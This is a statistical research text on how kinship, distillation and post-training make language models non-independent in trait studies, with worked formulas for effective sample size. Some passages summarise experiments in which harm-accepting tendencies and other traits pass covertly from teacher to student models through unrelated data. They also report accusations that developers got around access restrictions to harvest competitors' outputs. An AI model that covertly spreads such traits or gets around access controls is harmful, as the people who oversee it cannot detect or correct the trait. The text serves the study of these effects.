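Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models are by comparing their mistakes, because two accurate models will agree on many questions just by both being right. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. In a third data set, models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers correlated two models' differences from human ratings.

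| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Responses per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | .423 | .600 | |
| Agreement expected from random errors | .127 | .333 | |
| Added by same company | .066 | .022 | .021 |
| Added by same architecture | .076 | | |

The last two rows are regression coefficients that hold the models' accuracy constant. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that share both a company and an architecture agree on about 14 percentage points more of their errors than two that share neither. The company coefficient is much smaller on Helm, and for the résumé ratings its standard error is .012, so it could be zero. Family membership matters, but it accounts for only part of the agreement, since models from different companies also agree far more often than they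 would by chance.

Very little output is enough to recognize related models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten requests for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favorite color, in four languages and usually 30 times each. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.

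Bruckner used these answers as a fingerprint and compared fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models give each answer equally often and 1 when they have no answers in common. The median distance was .140 between two halves of one model's own answers and .463 between different models. For 59.5% of the models, the model with the closest fingerprint belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method found the right family for 90% of GPT models, but for only 58% of Claude and Llama models and 55% of Gemini models.

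However, the fingerprints did not group the models neatly by family. When Bruckner divided all the models into 19 clusters, the number of family labels, the clusters' agreement with the families was only .023 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A model's closest relative is often easy to find, even though the family as a whole is spread out.

### Whether traits follow kinship

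Two models can share errors and favorite numbers without being equally cautious or talkative. Direct evidence that families share traits is mixed. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI-2, a long clinical personality questionnaire, and found that models from the same family tended to group together on a two-dimensional map of the scores, but instruction-tuned models lay well apart from their base models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same provider expressed more similar values in their answers than models from different providers.

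*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) found much less clustering by family. The researchers asked 19 models in Russian for their opinions of 500 people, places and events connected with post-Soviet countries, and had other models rate the emotional tone of the answers. They sorted the 19 models into three groups by tone and by how often the answers were generic. Qwen and Mistral models each appeared in all three groups. The four Qwen models differed in size, specialty and generation, though, so "Qwen" may be too broad a label.

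Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, held the base model constant. They took four assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B with different post-training and measured how often each one softened its claims in a forum discussion. In replies to Meta's own assistant, the rates were:

| Assistant | Share of replies that hedge |
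|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | .40 |
| Tülu 3, DPO version | .28 |
| Tülu 3, RLVR version | .29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | .20 |

The four assistants hedged at different rates even though they share a base model. The two Tülu models, which also share much of their post-training, hedged at almost the same rate. The exact rates are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues detected hedging with a list of 18 cues, and the results agreed only fairly well with those of a model judge on these data (κ = .38, where 1 is perfect agreement).

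Families also differ in how alike their members are. For each of 40 traits, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured the largest difference between any two models in a family. These differences averaged .26 for ChatGPT models and .13 for both Gemini and Anthropic models. A researcher therefore has to estimate similarity for each trait, and one value may not suit every family.

### The effective sample size of a correlation

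The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision as the related models in the panel. To derive it, suppose that the two measures, x and y, are unrelated and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation across n models is then approximately the average product:

r ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

Its expected value is zero, so its variance is the expected value of its square. Squaring the sum produces one term for every ordered pair of models, including each model paired with itself:

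Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ]

Because x and y are unrelated, each expected value splits into E[xᵢxⱼ] times E[yᵢyⱼ]. These are the similarities of models i and j on the two measures, sₓ(i,j) and s_y(i,j). Both are 1 when a model is paired with itself. If the models are independent, all other pairs contribute zero, and the variance is n/n², or 1/n. The effective sample size n_eff is the number that makes 1/n_eff equal to the actual variance:

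n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ sₓ(i,j) · s_y(i,j)

Similar formulas have long been used for measurements that resemble their neighbors in time or space. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for time series, which adds 1 to the result, and credits it to Clifford and colleagues' work on spatial data. In an example from *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022), 480 monthly observations are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, or 25 when successive months are more alike.

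Take a panel like Contreras's, with families of 4, 3, 3 and 2 plus 13 models that have no siblings. The 25 self-pairs add 25 to the sum. The family of four contains 12 ordered pairs of siblings, the two families of three contain 6 each, and the family of two contains 2, for a total of 26. If siblings have an assumed similarity of .7 on both measures, each pair adds .7 × .7 = .49, or 12.74 in all. Assuming that models from different families are unrelated,

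n_eff = 25² / (25 + 12.74) = 625 / 37.74 ≈ 16.6

The 95% interval around a correlation of .40 would then run from about −.11 to .74, instead of .01 to .69. A significance test that assumes 25 independent models would give false positives about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

The table shows how the result changes with the similarities and with the makeup of the panel. Both panels have 25 models.

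| Sibling similarity on x and y | Families of 4, 3, 3 and 2, plus 13 single models | Five families of five |
|---|---|---|
| .3 and .3 | 22.9 | 18.4 |
| .7 and .7 | 16.6 | 8.4 |
| .9 and .9 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| .7 and .3 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| .7 and 0 | 25 | 25 |

In the last row, siblings are alike on only one measure, and the panel loses nothing. Suppose four siblings all describe themselves as unusually brief, but their replies vary in length as much as those of unrelated models. Some of the four will write more than average and others less, so their products xᵢyᵢ will have different signs and tend to cancel. If their replies were also alike in length, all four products would usually have the same sign and push the correlation in one direction. Cliff and colleagues likewise note that the correction is unnecessary when either of two time series has independent values.

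An average over the panel lacks this protection because it involves only one measure. The usual correction divides the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of members in each group and ρ is their similarity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. For families of unequal size, the calculation above with .7 in place of .49 gives an effective sample size of 14.5 for the panel's average score. Votes lose information in a similar way. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges.

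The formula assumes that the measures are truly unrelated. This is the right assumption for a significance test, but it makes intervals around a large correlation only approximate. The formula also corrects the precision of a correlation without changing the correlation itself, so in case 1 of the invented panel, r would still be .70 even though there is no relationship within either family.

### Remedies that use family labels

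The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. In the 25-model panel this leaves 17 models, close to the effective sample size of 16.6, so it loses little precision if siblings are as similar as that figure assumes. If their similarity is only .3, it discards the equivalent of almost six models. The result also depends on which siblings are kept, and there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible panels. Calculating the correlation in all 72 shows how much the choice matters. Averaging the siblings' scores avoids the choice but hides any relationship within families.

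Some researchers limit the size of families instead. The nine-model panel in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), chosen to calibrate the difficulty of test items, has three Qwen models, three Gemma models, two Mistral models and one DeepSeek distillation. The cap of three prevents any one family from dominating. But if models in the same family had a similarity of .7 on both measures, a correlation across all nine would have an effective sample size of only 5.1.

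A statistical model with family random effects keeps every subject. It fits the equation at the start of this section to both measures at once and estimates one correlation between the family parts and another between the model parts. Jäger used this method to separate the .58 from the −.07. It would also distinguish the two invented cases, at least in a larger panel.

The second estimate, the correlation within families, is imprecise with only 25 models. Thirteen models have no siblings among the 25, so they provide no information about differences within families. The other 12 provide only eight independent differences from their family averages, which makes the estimate about as imprecise as a correlation from nine unrelated models. Random effects also assume that all siblings are equally similar. Jäger points out that this treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek. In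 Contreras's panel, it would treat GPT-5.4 as equally close to GPT-5.4 Mini and to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model.

Resampling whole developers, as Wang and colleagues did with their safety scores, requires no assumption about how similar a developer's models are to each other. It works like Contreras's bootstrap, except that each resample draws 17 developers, with all of their models, instead of 25 individual models. The resulting interval accounts for any similarity among models from the same developer.

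Bootstrapping by developer works best with many developers. A large or unusual family can make the results vary widely between draws, because many draws leave it out. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how unstable such methods can be with 20 groups, which in that study were test items rather than developers. An ordinary test of one effect gave p = .025, while the bootstrap gave p = .18, even though 99.5% of the draws agreed on the effect's direction. A few draws with almost no harmful answers had produced extreme standard errors.

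Leaving out one family at a time tests only whether the result depends on a single developer. When Contreras refit his five factors this way, verbosity turned out to rely heavily on OpenAI's models. In case 1 of the invented panel, removing either family would reduce the correlation from .70 to zero. But if a third family also scored high on both measures, like family B, removing B or the new family would leave a large correlation, even though the whole pattern would still come from three families. The method also doesn't provide a confidence interval.

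### Using a family tree

Biologists have a method that uses how closely subjects are related, rather than which family they belong to. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace the problem to Francis Galton, who observed in 1889 that societies with a shared history are not independent cases. Biologists and linguists tried for decades to select unrelated species or languages. They had to discard most of their data, and their samples still included distant relatives.

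In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing differences instead. Two sister species are alike because of everything that happened before they split, but any difference between them must have arisen afterwards. That difference, called a contrast, is independent of the rest of the tree. Felsenstein assumed that a trait drifts randomly, with a variance proportional to the time elapsed. If branches of length v_A and v_B separate species A and B from their common ancestor, the standardized contrast is

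(x_A − x_B) / √(v_A + v_B)

The calculation then replaces the pair with an estimate for their ancestor, compares that estimate with the ancestor's nearest relative, and continues down to the root. A tree that always splits in two gives n − 1 contrasts for n species. The researcher calculates the contrasts for both traits and checks whether they are correlated.

In case 1 of the invented panel, the contrast between A1 and A3 is −2 for self-rated caution and 0 for refusals, before standardizing. The contrast between their average and A2 is 0 for caution and 3 for refusals. Multiplying the caution and refusal values gives zero for both contrasts, and the same is true in family B. The gap between the families, which produced the entire correlation of .70, is now one of five contrasts.

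Grafen extended the idea in 1989 with phylogenetic regression. It fits the usual line, y = α + βx + ε, but lets the errors ε of two relatives correlate according to how much ancestry they share. The method allows other assumptions about how traits change and can handle an incomplete tree. If traits drift randomly and the tree always splits in two, it gives the same results as Felsenstein's contrasts.

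In his second example, Jäger examined whether languages that prefer prefixes to suffixes also tend to have prepositions, using 422 languages. With family random effects, the correlation was .71 between families and .50 within them, but the within-family interval ran from −.67 to .98. Adding a tree gave an estimate of .35, with a much narrower interval of .07 to .62. Jäger let both features change along the tree instead of treating one as a fixed predictor. The same approach makes sense for two trait measures.

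Applying this to language models requires a tree of models. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, built one with methods from population genetics. In their analogy, a model is a population, a piece of text to be continued is a gene, and the possible continuations are alleles, the variants of a gene. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose 128 text fragments, cut off partway through, from a collection of mathematics or code.
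2. Have each model continue each fragment 32 times, and record the first four characters. Using characters avoids false differences between models that split words into different tokens, the units in which they generate text.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of models from how often they give the same continuations.
4. Convert the similarities S into distances, −log S, and use a standard algorithm called neighbor joining to build the tree.

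If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of fragment g that begin with a, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² · Σ P₂(a|g)²]

with each sum taken over all fragments and continuations. Suppose there is just one fragment. The first model continues it with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, and the second does so 60% and 40% of the time. The numerator is .48 + .08 = .56, the denominator is √(.68 × .52) = .59, and the similarity is about .94.

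Yax and colleagues tested the method on five Mistral-based models whose ancestry was public, and it produced a tree with the correct branches. They then applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and recovered most of the known families. A later method, *LLM DNA* (2025), also put successive generations of models in roughly the right order without using their release dates.

These trees are less suitable for phylogenetic regression than they look. In biology the common ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is in the same panel as its descendants, and the algorithm places them all at the tips. Chat services add hidden text to prompts, so two models may not be continuing the same fragment. A model can also learn from several others, including models from other developers, which a branching tree can't represent.

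Adjusting for a tree based on outputs would also remove some differences in ability, and possibly some in the traits being studied, because the distances between models are related to ability. Yax and colleagues used these distances to predict the benchmark scores of families they had left out, with an average correlation of .68. The assumption that traits drift gradually is also doubtful, because one round of post-training can change a trait abruptly.

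Before using a tree, a researcher can test whether the trait follows it. One such test shuffles the scores among the models many times and checks whether related models' real scores are more alike than their shuffled scores. Small panels also limit these tests. Macklin-Cordes and Round note that one common measure of how closely a trait follows a tree is unreliable with fewer than 20 tips (here, models).

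### What counts as a family

All of these methods depend on how the researcher groups the models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a family label combines size, base model, post-training recipe and runtime settings, such as whether the model reasons at length before answering. Documented ancestry can also be a poor guide to how similar models are. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's data its fingerprint is closer to those of Qwen models than to that of any Llama model. He attributes this to heavy post-training. For a trait that mostly comes from post-training, it may be better to group models by post-training recipe than by base model.

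The definition of a family changes the effective sample size. Contreras counted each developer's models as one family, which groups Gemma 3 27B with two Gemini models and GPT-OSS 120B with three GPT-5.4 models. If those two open-weight models counted as separate families, the panel would have families of 3, 3, 2 and 2 plus 15 single models. At a similarity of .7, its effective sample size would rise from 16.6 to 19.0. If Contreras's families stayed the same but three of the 13 single models shared a base model and a training recipe, it would fall from 16.6 to 15.4.

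Researchers can't estimate the similarity within families precisely from these data, because only four families in the panel have more than one member. They can still report results for several plausible groupings and similarities, which they should choose before seeing the correlation. Adding a model from a new family generally helps more than adding one from a family already in the panel. In the original 25-model panel, a 26th model with no relatives would raise the effective sample size from 16.6 to 17.4, while a fifth OpenAI model would lower it to about 15.8 and make an equally weighted correlation depend even more on OpenAI.

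## How distillation and shared data link models from different developers

The effective sample size of 16.6 for the 25-model panel was calculated on the assumption that models from different developers are unrelated. In practice, models with different names can come to resemble each other by three routes.

Shared web text is one link between models from different developers. Developers train on many of the same pages, and chatbots now write a good part of them. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 31.1% of quality-filtered web text from August 2026 is AI-generated. A developer that never queries a competitor's model will still train on some of that model's output.

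Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model wrote, is another link. If two developers train on the same examples, their models share a teacher, even if neither developer chose that teacher.

The most direct route is distillation from a particular model. The teacher model can supply answers for the student model to train on. It can also grade the student's own answers, so that the student learns the teacher's judgments without copying its words.

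These links form a network. Suppose developer A's model generates a data set, developers B and C both train their models on it, and developer D distills B's model. If B's and C's models each have a similarity of .7 to A's and nothing else in common, their expected similarity to each other is .7 × .7 = .49. If D's model has a similarity of .7 to B's, its expected similarity to C's is .7 × .49 = .34, although C and D have had no dealings. Counting each developer's model as an independent subject would overlook these similarities.

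Sorting the models into larger groups doesn't solve the problem, because a student can have several teachers. If D was also trained on the outputs of a model E, any grouping that keeps related models together has to put all five in one group, even though E is unrelated to A, B and C.

### Whether tendencies travel with the answers

A shared teacher matters to a trait study only if students pick up its tendencies as well as its knowledge. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested this with three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as teachers: the original, a copy they trained to accept harm, and a copy they trained to avoid it. They trained the two copies using 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. All three teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

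They trained three smaller models on each teacher's answers. The students then played an agent that had to choose between pursuing its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the student models avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | .25 | .51 | .56 |
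| Qwen2.5-7B as student | .31 | .46 | .59 |
| Granite-4.1-8B as student | .28 | .45 | .52 |

The third student model, Ministral-8B, showed the same order. Granite comes from IBM and Ministral from Mistral, so the tendency passed between models from different developers.

Transfer was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher. The clearest result came from Ministral-8B, a student by the same developer, which kept the full order with smaller gaps. Qwen2.5-7B kept only the order of the two extremes, and the three Granite students hardly differed.

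The transfer was also narrow, since the students' scores on two tests of compliance with harmful requests followed no consistent order by teacher. Related models can therefore be alike on one trait but no more alike than unrelated models on another. Their relatedness makes a correlation between two measures less precise only when they are alike on both.

Much of the effect depended on a few words. At about 2% of the positions in the answers, the two altered teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Excluding those positions from training cut the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions barely changed the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly widened it for Granite.

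Other precautions didn't remove the effect either. Having another model rewrite the answers changed the size of the gap but didn't close it. Later training on human preferences made the students avoid harm more often, but Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than students of the original teacher (.66 against .73). In another test, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite picked up the tendency even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. A developer can therefore clean and rewrite distilled data, post-train the student thoroughly, and still get a model that resembles its teacher.

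We can't tell from this experiment how much similarity distillation creates among released models. Tang and Yen deliberately made their teacher models differ, and each student learned from one teacher at a time, whereas commercial models usually learn from many sources.

### Traits in unrelated data

A trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this and called it subliminal learning. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) summarize the main experiments in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. A teacher model with some trait, such as a favorite animal, continued sequences of numbers. A filter removed any output that contained words, and a student model trained on the rest acquired the trait. The transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model or to behave very similarly from the start.

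The shared base matters for a mathematical reason. Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in output on the training data. The teacher's outputs on those data then differ from the base model's by JΔ_T. A student that starts from the same base and learns to reduce the squared difference takes a first step of

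Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T

where η is the step size. Multiplying the two changes gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so the student's parameters either move partly in the teacher's direction or don't move in that direction at all. This holds whatever the data are about, and is a simplified version of a result that Cloud and colleagues proved. A student built on a different base has a different J, and its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's, so imitating number sequences isn't guaranteed to bring it closer to the trait.

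Vo and colleagues tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favor owls, had these teachers continue number sequences, and trained fresh copies of the original model on the output. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. The teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. The first generation did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers.

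These percentages describe favorable cases, since Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so almost none of its output passed, and the trait disappeared.

The result also depended on the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Without the default system prompt, none of the 180 tenth-generation answers mentioned an owl, but measurements inside the networks still showed part of the teachers' shift. Whether two related models look alike can therefore depend on the prompt.

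Subliminal learning is most relevant to models from different developers when both build on the same open-weight base. When the bases differ, traits seem to transfer better through ordinary language than through numbers. Vo and colleagues cite a study in which Aden-Ali and colleagues used ordinary language to transfer traits between architectures, which fits the results with Granite and Ministral.

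It's less clear how much of this applies to large-scale training. Vo and colleagues used adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, as did Tang and Yen. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Nief and colleagues in which subliminal learning disappeared when the whole network was trained.

### Habits in using tools

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of distillation in how models use software tools. Models that complete the same task share many steps, so even unrelated models look alike. To cancel a flight, for example, every model has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first. Yang and colleagues therefore treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it, and measured how similarly models used the optional ones. They averaged this measure with two others, which compared how models order their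 calls (for example, whether they check a change after making it) and how they reuse earlier results.

To test the combined score, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 customer-service sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The student's similarity to Claude rose from .59 to .72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the training, fell from .64 to .59. A standard measure that didn't separate out the mandatory steps rose by .23 toward Claude and .20 toward R1, so it could hardly distinguish the teacher from the control. This is good evidence that the score can detect a teacher, but it comes from only one student and one teacher, tested on the same kind of task as the training data.

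Yang and colleagues also compared 18 released models with the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most similar model from another developer was the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with a similarity score of .827, compared with .830 for Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and .761 for GPT-5. The researchers read this as a sign that Kimi-K2 inherited habits from Claude. Either direct distillation or synthetic data generated with Claude for someone else would explain the score.

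### Released models that read like Claude or GPT

Desai and colleagues found similar resemblances in models' prose. They had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five language models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. The three best detectors named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The best of these detectors was right for only 35% of the texts by the other eight developers' models.

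The three detectors misattributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by several other recent models to GPT. Desai and colleagues note that these errors are consistent with reports of distillation by companies and governments.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers, which would pass on Claude's judgments rather than its wording. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic later named Alibaba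 and Zhipu (Z.AI) as well.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. In September 2026, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Three US agencies published an advisory the same month. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and that Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI each drew on Claude and GPT. They also name MiniMax and StepFun.

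None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Two months before the advisory, Shen reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3 (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). American developers distill competitors' models too, and Desai and colleagues cite Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI models.

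| Model | Developer | Detectors usually name | Reported teachers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Claude | Claude, GPT | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | Claude | Claude, GPT | Anthropic, US agencies |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | GPT | Claude, GPT | Anthropic, US agencies |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | GPT | Claude, GPT | Anthropic, US agencies |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | GPT | OpenAI models | Elon Musk |

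The reports are about developers and may not apply to the particular models in the table. Most of the reports come from competitors or a rival government. Anthropic describes its evidence but doesn't publish the underlying records, and we can't tell from a count of exchanges which released model, if any, was trained on them. Musk's testimony is stronger evidence because he was describing his own company.

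### Why resemblance isn't proof

A simpler explanation for the detectors' errors may be that a detector that doesn't recognize a model guesses a famous developer whose text it has often seen. Desai and colleagues think this explains most cases in which the detectors attributed open-weight models' texts to Claude, because the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive habits in those texts. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the original Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but found far fewer of those habits in them than in Kimi K3's texts.

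Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are harder to explain this way. All three detectors detected the same dry wit as in Claude's writing, and Argon also detected the same spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. These models probably write like Claude, but they could have acquired the style from synthetic data or from web pages that Claude wrote.

A model's prose may not reveal which models it was distilled from. Anthropic attributes by far the largest of the three distillation campaigns it reported to MiniMax, yet the detectors found few or none of Claude's habits in texts by MiniMax M3. Anthropic reports that the campaign targeted coding and tool use, so any inherited habits may appear there instead.

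A chatbot wrongly calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is even weaker evidence of distillation, because a model can learn those names from the many web pages that contain conversations with well-known assistants. The lack of a wrong name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can easily delete a competitor's name from its training data.

Even proof of distillation wouldn't establish that two models share a trait, because models with similar styles can have very different traits. Tang and Yen's two altered teachers would have chosen the same next word at about 98% of positions in their answers, but their Qwen2.5-7B students differed by nearly 28 percentage points in how often they avoided harm.

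### What hidden links do to the sample size

For a panel study, the cause of a likeness matters less than its size. In the 25-model panel, the 25 self-pairs and the 26 ordered pairs of siblings added up to 37.74. Now suppose that four of the 13 models without siblings each have a similarity of .5 to the three Claude models and .3 to one another, on both measures. The links to Claude make 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, or 24 ordered pairs, and add 24 × .5² = 6. The links among the four make 12 ordered pairs and add 12 × .3² = 1.08. The effective sample size is then

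n_eff = 625 / (37.74 + 6 + 1.08) = 625 / 44.82 ≈ 13.9

If the four models resemble one another only because each resembles the Claude models, their expected similarity is about .31, so the figure of .3 is not a significant extra assumption.

The 95% interval around a correlation of .40 widens from [−.11, .74] to [−.17, .77]. The false-positive rate of a significance test that assumes 25 independent models would rise from 12% to about 17%. The next table shows how these results change with the strength of the links.

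| Similarity of the four to each Claude model | Similarity of the four to one another | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| .3 | .1 | 15.6 |
| .5 | .3 | 13.9 |
| .7 | .5 | 11.9 |

Methods based on developer labels miss these links. Excluding Anthropic's models would leave four models that still carry some of Claude's tendencies. Resampling whole developers would treat those four as independent of Anthropic and of one another. A researcher could merge them with Anthropic's models, which reduces the 17 groups to 13. But if just one of the four also learned from GPT, OpenAI's four models would have to be added too, making a single group of 11 models. A table of pairwise similarities avoids this merging because it can show that a model is similar to two others that are not similar to each other.

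### Measuring similarity when developers don't disclose it

Developers rarely publish everything their models learned from, so researchers may have to fill in that table from the models' behavior. PhyloLM, one-word fingerprints and the tool-use score all provide distances between models, but none of them measures similarity on the trait being studied.

Published similarity scores also have the wrong baseline for calculating effective sample size. On the tool-use measure, all 18 models scored between .715 and .843 against Claude. If a researcher entered .8 for all 600 ordered pairs in a panel of 25, on both measures, the effective sample size would be 625 / (25 + 600 × .64), or 1.5. That is far too low, because a likeness that every model shares equally moves all the models' trait scores together, and the correlation subtracts the average. Much of this shared likeness may come from common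 web text. The effective sample size falls only when some models are more alike than the rest of the panel.

A researcher who inferred kinship between models from their phrasing would get a rather different network from one who used their tool habits. Yang and colleagues also had a language model rate how similarly the models phrased their replies. Across 16 models from other developers, similarity to Claude in phrasing correlated .49 with similarity to Claude in tool use, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other.

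It's tempting to avoid this mismatch by estimating similarity from the trait scores themselves, but that is circular. Take standardized scores x and y. The obvious estimate of how alike models i and j are on x is the product xᵢxⱼ, which is large when both lie far from the average on the same side. If the researcher does the same for y, the sum in the formula for the effective sample size becomes

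Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ = (Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ)² = n²r²

and n_eff = n² / n²r² = 1/r². The standard error, 1/√n_eff, is then equal to the size of r. Every correlation, whether .05 or .95, would be exactly one standard error from zero, and no result could ever be significant.

Less crude methods have a milder form of the same fault. If caution drives scores on both a questionnaire and a behavioral test, cautious models will have similar scores on both. A clustering method will then label them as relatives, and the correction will discount the agreement the researcher wants to test.

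It is safer to estimate the similarity between models from other material and fix the estimates before looking at the correlation. A researcher could measure how quickly similarity on other traits falls as the distance between models' fingerprints grows, then apply the same curve to the traits under study. This is still a compromise, because scores for other traits on the same questionnaire may reflect the same answering habits, while material unrelated to the trait may miss a link like the one in Tang and Yen's experiment. The researcher can also calculate the effective sample size twice, once including the links from reported cases of distillation and once excluding them.

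## When post-training makes assistants score alike

Adding unrelated models to a panel only helps if they score differently. Post-training often reduces these differences, because most developers want a helpful, polite and even-tempered assistant. People call the result convergence, which can mean similar trait profiles (models are high on the same traits and low on the same others), small between-model variance on one trait, or similar text. Only small between-model variance directly weakens a correlation across models, and the other two can occur without it.

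### Similar profiles, different scores

The four models below are invented, and the numbers are their true scores on a five-point scale.

| Model | Agreeableness | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

All four models are agreeable, open and calm, and the correlation between any two models' profiles over the three traits is at least .98. But a correlation across models is unaffected by what the profiles have in common. It depends on how the models differ, and their agreeableness scores have a variance of .05. If averaging over many runs reduces the error in each score to a standard deviation (SD) of .05, the error variance is .0025 and the reliability is .05 / .0525, or .95. The scores would then put the four models in the right order almost every time.

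Models in real panels can score close together and still differ measurably. The nine models in the Shao study shared a prosocial profile but differed detectably on 19 of 20 dimensions. The deference scores in the Contreras study covered only a small part of the scale but were highly repeatable.

### The two costs of a narrow spread

When post-training makes assistants score alike, their trait scores become less reliable. Suppose the error in a trait score has an SD of .3. If the models' true scores have an SD of 1.0, the reliability is 1 / (1 + .09) = .92. If post-training reduces the true SD to .4 and the error stays the same, the reliability falls to .16 / (.16 + .09) = .64. If the error is only noise between runs, a researcher can restore the reliability to .92 by collecting 6.25 times as many runs.

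The other cost remains even when the scores contain no error. It is called range restriction, a narrowed spread of scores that lowers the correlations researchers can observe. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, describe the usual case, in which an employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants but has performance data only for the people it hired. A standard formula for this problem comes from the psychologist Robert Thorndike. In the notation of the psych package documentation's *rangeCorrection*, R and S are the correlation and the SD of the predictor in the full group, and r and s are the same quantities in the selected group:

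R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

Solving for r, with u = s/S, shows what the narrower spread does to the correlation:

r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

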